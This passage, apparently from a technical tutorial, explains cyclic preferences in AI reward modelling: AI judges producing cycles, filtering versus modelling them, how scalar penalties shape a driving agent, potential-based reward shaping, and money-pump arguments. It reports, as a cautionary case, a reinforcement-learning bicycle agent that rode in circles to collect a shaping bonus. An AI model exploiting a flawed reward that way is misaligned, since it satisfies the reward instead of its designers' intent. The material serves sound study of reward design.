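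Sometimes the missing information is about the situation. One person may prefer a short answer when in a hurry and a long one when studying, and the comparisons will look inconsistent unless the data record the situation. Halpern and colleagues note that the usual approach treats the people who supply feedback as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. Dropping that assumption and splitting the data leaves less for each reward model, which already has to generalise from a few people, prompts and answers to many more.

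A designer can repair a rule that combines several features by stating how much of one feature is worth how much of another. The three possible partners from the earlier example each scored 3 when intelligence, looks and wealth counted equally. If intelligence counts double, P scores 5, Q scores 4 and R scores 3. Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, names two conditions that lead to cycles: several criteria and an imperfect ability to tell options apart. A fixed exchange rate between features deals with both only if the judge also counts small differences.

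AI judges may not apply the weights they are given. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared four prompts for an AI judge, one of which set weights of 30 per cent for factual accuracy, 25 for format, 20 for clarity, 15 for engagement and 10 for the handling of ambiguity. A judge that applied these weights consistently would never produce a cycle, but the judge given this prompt produced cycles on 6.7 per cent of questions, the highest rate of the four. These cycles are errors by the designer's own standard, because the prompt stated the trade-off.

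### Filtering cycles out

Liu and colleagues assume that cycles are mostly random errors and remove them before training. The judge compares every pair of answers to a question. A program then looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts, deletes those verdicts, and scores each answer by its remaining wins minus remaining losses.

Their illustration has five answers, here called V, W, X, Y and Z. Each beats all the later ones, except that Z beats W. Counting wins gives 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, which leaves two ties. Deleting Z's win over W and scoring each answer by wins minus losses gives 4, 1, 0, −2 and −3, with no ties.

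Finding the best ranking is NP-hard in general, so the program uses a shortcut. It puts an answer that no other beats at the front, puts one that beats no other at the back, and otherwise takes the answer with the most wins minus losses. Even in this example, the shortcut must break a tie between W and X after placing V. If it takes X, it deletes two verdicts, including W's correct win over X.

The argument for deleting these verdicts assumes that a true ranking exists and that each verdict is right with the same probability p, which is above one half. A wrong verdict about two answers forms a cycle with any answer ranked between them if the judge compares that answer correctly with both, which has probability p². A wrong verdict about answers far apart in the ranking therefore tends to form many cycles. A right verdict is part of a cycle only if another verdict in that cycle is wrong. In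 simulations with 8 to 12 answers, 85 per cent of the deleted verdicts were wrong, compared with 20 per cent of all verdicts.

In those simulations, 10 to 30 per cent of verdicts were random errors, which is probably far more than real judges make. With four answers per question, real judges produced a cycle on between 5.0 per cent (GPT-5.2) and 8.2 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2) of questions, while coin tosses would produce one on 62.5 per cent. Under the paper's own noise model, rates this low imply that only about two or three verdicts in 100 are random errors. The filter also misses consistent biases, such as a preference for long answers, because they produce no cycles.

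Liu and colleagues used the filtered scores to train Qwen3-14B, a language model, on 1,000 user queries, with five runs for each method. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the model scored 52.9 with the filter and 51.6 with plain win rates, and each method's scores had a standard deviation of about one point. The gain was clearer on the first turn of MT-Bench, a test of conversation, where the model scored 8.06 out of 10 with the filter and 7.58 with plain win rates.

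Another of their comparisons casts doubt on the Arena-Hard gain. In it, the least-squares scores from the Hodge decomposition reached 52.5. When the judge has compared every pair and there are no ties, these scores rank and space the answers exactly as win rates do. A gap of 0.9 between two nearly identical methods suggests that a gap of 1.3 could easily be luck.

Reversing the contradictory verdicts instead of deleting them gave 51.0. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that cycles come largely from uncertainty. But reversing verdicts would also do harm if the cycles were real, so the result does not distinguish real cycles from those caused by uncertainty.

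On a real cycle such as the dice, the filter's result is arbitrary. Each die has one win and one loss, so the shortcut has to break a three-way tie. Taking A first deletes C's win over A and gives A the highest score. Taking B first deletes A's win over B, the most one-sided of the three results, and gives B the highest score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard valid preferences when real cycles are common, and suggest checking whether the same pattern recurs across many samples.

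### Building cycles into the model

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, keep the cycles and give them a separate part of the preference model. The log-odds that answer y beats answer z are

r(y) − r(z) + c(y, z),

where r is an ordinary score and c is the cyclic part. In the simplest version, each answer also has a position on a circle, and c(y, z) is proportional to the sine of the angle from y to z. Each answer therefore has an advantage over those less than half a turn ahead of it, and three evenly spaced answers form a cycle.

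This model can reproduce the dice exactly. The earlier decomposition gave scores of 0.16 for A, 0 for C and −0.16 for B, and a cyclic part of 0.50 for each pair. Placing the dice 120 degrees apart and multiplying the sine of that angle by 0.575 gives the cyclic part. The log-odds of A over B are then 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.50 = 0.82, which matches the dice.

An earlier design, the General Preference Model, uses only the positions. With a single circle, it cannot represent a fourth die that always rolls 7. To beat the other three dice, the new die would need them all in the half-circle ahead of it, but three positions within half a circle cannot form a cycle. More dimensions help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle for which the model cannot represent an option that beats every member. With a separate score, the new die only needs a high enough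 value of r.

They tested this on artificial data in which three answers formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. The models first learned that the fourth answer was best, which raised their accuracy from about 50 to 75 per cent, because that answer appears in half of the six pairs. They then learned the cycle. The new model completed the first stage faster than a four-dimensional General Preference Model and ended with higher accuracy. The researchers built the cycles into the data, so this test shows that the model can represent cycles, but not whether a model of real feedback has to.

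Its advantage on real comparisons was small. On RewardBench 2, which tests picking the best of four answers, a version built on the small model Gemma-2B scored 57.6 per cent, compared with 55.9 for a Bradley–Terry model and 56.4 for the General Preference Model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 71.0, 70.1 and 70.1, in the same order. Removing one of the design's constraints from a larger version raised its score to 71.2, so differences of about a point may have little to do with cycles. Huang and colleagues also stress the results on questions with several equally valid answers, where the Llama version led by 74.5 to 73.5 per cent. Scores on those questions move in steps of about 0.98 points, which suggests that the lead was a single question.

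The cyclic part isn't purely cyclic, either. The answers' positions should average to the centre of the circle, so that no answer has an overall advantage. In the trained Gemma model, the average was (0.13, −0.51), about half the circle's radius from the centre. Each answer's position therefore gives it an advantage or disadvantage against the average answer, which produces a ranking. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may have captured some of the ordered signal, so its size is not a reliable measure of how cyclic people's preferences are.

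They then used the preference model to train a language model by self-play. In round t, they multiplied the ordered part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The first round therefore ignored cycles, and by the third the weights were 1.58 and 0.42. With the Gemma-based preference model, the trained policy scored 46.8 per cent on Arena-Hard, compared with 40.9 for training on a Bradley–Terry model. Although the method was designed to model cycles, giving them less weight during training raised its score on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, to 44.75 per cent, 1.75 points more than with equal weights throughout.

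Both papers report better chatbots, but neither shows whether the cycles in its data would persist if the comparisons were repeated. Filtering is reasonable if a cycle disappears, and a model with a cyclic part would only have learned noise. If the cycle persists, deleting a verdict hides a conflict that the designer should settle.

### How a scalar reward can hide a choice

Replacing cyclic comparisons with a scalar reward carries the opposite risk, because the reward may contain a number that nobody had a good reason to choose. The car race described earlier shows how much such a number can matter. Gilbert and colleagues also tried a penalty of 25 for going off the track, in addition to the penalties of 10 and 40.

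| Agent | Races in which it went off | Average finishing time | Result for the dominance agent against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 10 | 48% | 4.34 | won 37%, lost 36% |
| Penalty of 25 | 31% | 7.14 | won 48%, lost 34% |
| Penalty of 40 | 26% | 9.09 | won 54%, lost 34% |
| Probabilistic dominance | 41% | 5.29 | – |

Each penalty gives a reward with a best policy and no cycles, but the policies are very different. The rules of the race don't determine whether the penalty for going off the track should be 10 or 40. A designer who tried only one value would see an agent that had learned its task and might not notice that the choice of penalty had determined how it drove.

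Probabilistic dominance also implies a penalty for going off, without anyone having to specify it. If we give all four agents the same penalty, the dominance agent has the lowest average cost when that penalty is between about 12 and 18. That range suits someone who wants to win races against similar drivers, but it would be far too low for someone who has to pay for the car.

### A bonus for going in circles

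A scalar reward can also make an agent go in circles. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. To help it, they added a reward for riding towards the goal, but no punishment for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, collecting the reward on one side of each circle and losing nothing on the other.

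Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simple numerical example. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal raises the reward for a step forward to 2, while the reward for a step back remains −1. Each forward-and-back cycle therefore yields a net reward of 1, and an agent that repeats it for long enough collects more reward than it would by going straight to the goal.

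The remedy is to charge 3 for each step back. A step forward and back then costs 2 in total, exactly as it did before there was a bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher nearer the goal. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

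γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. When we add up the discounted bonuses over a run, each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Only the potentials of the first and last states remain. If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, the bonuses change the total by −Φ(start), whatever the agent does, so they cannot change which policy is best.

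Ng and colleagues also proved that a bonus of any other form can make the agent choose a worse policy in some environment. A designer who knows the environment can safely make other changes to the reward, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) gives the full set of changes that preserve the best policies.

Without discounting, the rule requires the bonuses to sum to zero around every loop, which is the same condition that separates scalar rewards from cyclic preferences. The bicycle's bonuses and the dice's margins both violate this condition.

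The rule also makes the size of the bonus less critical, because doubling every potential leaves the best policy unchanged. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that these bonuses hardly sped up learning but were much more robust to changes of scale than ordinary ones. But they cannot correct the underlying reward. If the penalty for leaving the track is wrong, the best policy will be just as wrong after the designer adds a potential.

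### Is it irrational to have cyclic preferences?

Randløv and Alstrøm in effect rewarded their agent for going round in circles. In the money-pump argument, by contrast, the agent pays a penny for each swap from B to A, A to C and C back to B. According to Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010), most theorists conclude that violating transitivity is irrational, but Fishburn is among those who disagree.

This simple pump fails against an agent that knows the three offers in advance. The agent can see that if it takes C, it will then swap C for B. Because it prefers A to B, it pays a penny for A, refuses C, and pays nothing more.

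For this reason, *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) considers only agents that know what decisions they will face. A money pump can exploit even these agents. Suppose the agent holds A, and a trader announces three offers. The agent can first pay a penny to keep A and end the trading. If it refuses, it can swap A for B and stop. If it refuses again, it can swap A for C.

Working backwards, the agent would accept the last offer, because C beats A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave it with C, and since B beats C, it would accept B. Refusing the first offer would then leave it with B. The agent prefers A, even at the cost of a penny, so it pays. *Money-Pump Arguments* requires this kind of loss, in which the agent knew the whole problem beforehand and still paid for something it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

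The argument depends on what the preferences compare. A comment on the forum post *a confusion about preference orderings* points out that an agent that pays to go from A to B to C and back may simply like that sequence of events. Passengers on a sightseeing boat pay to return to where they started, and few people would call them irrational. Such an agent may still have ordered preferences over whole trajectories, which are what a policy produces.

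Fishburn's *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory* (1991) describes a long-standing division between the many economists and decision theorists who blame intransitive choices on bad experiments, carelessness or bias, and others who think these choices may result from reasoned comparison. Fishburn argued that reasonable people sometimes have cyclic preferences that reflect their true feelings. Klimenko traces the charge that intransitivity is irrational to Gordon Tullock in 1964, and cites Paul Anand's 1993 philosophical defence against it.

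The dice partly support Fishburn's side. The money pump assumes that a player who prefers C to A will pay to swap A for C. But in the game, a die only has to beat the one the opponent throws, not the one the player gave up. A player who knows that the opponent holds B should pay for A and then refuse to swap it for C.
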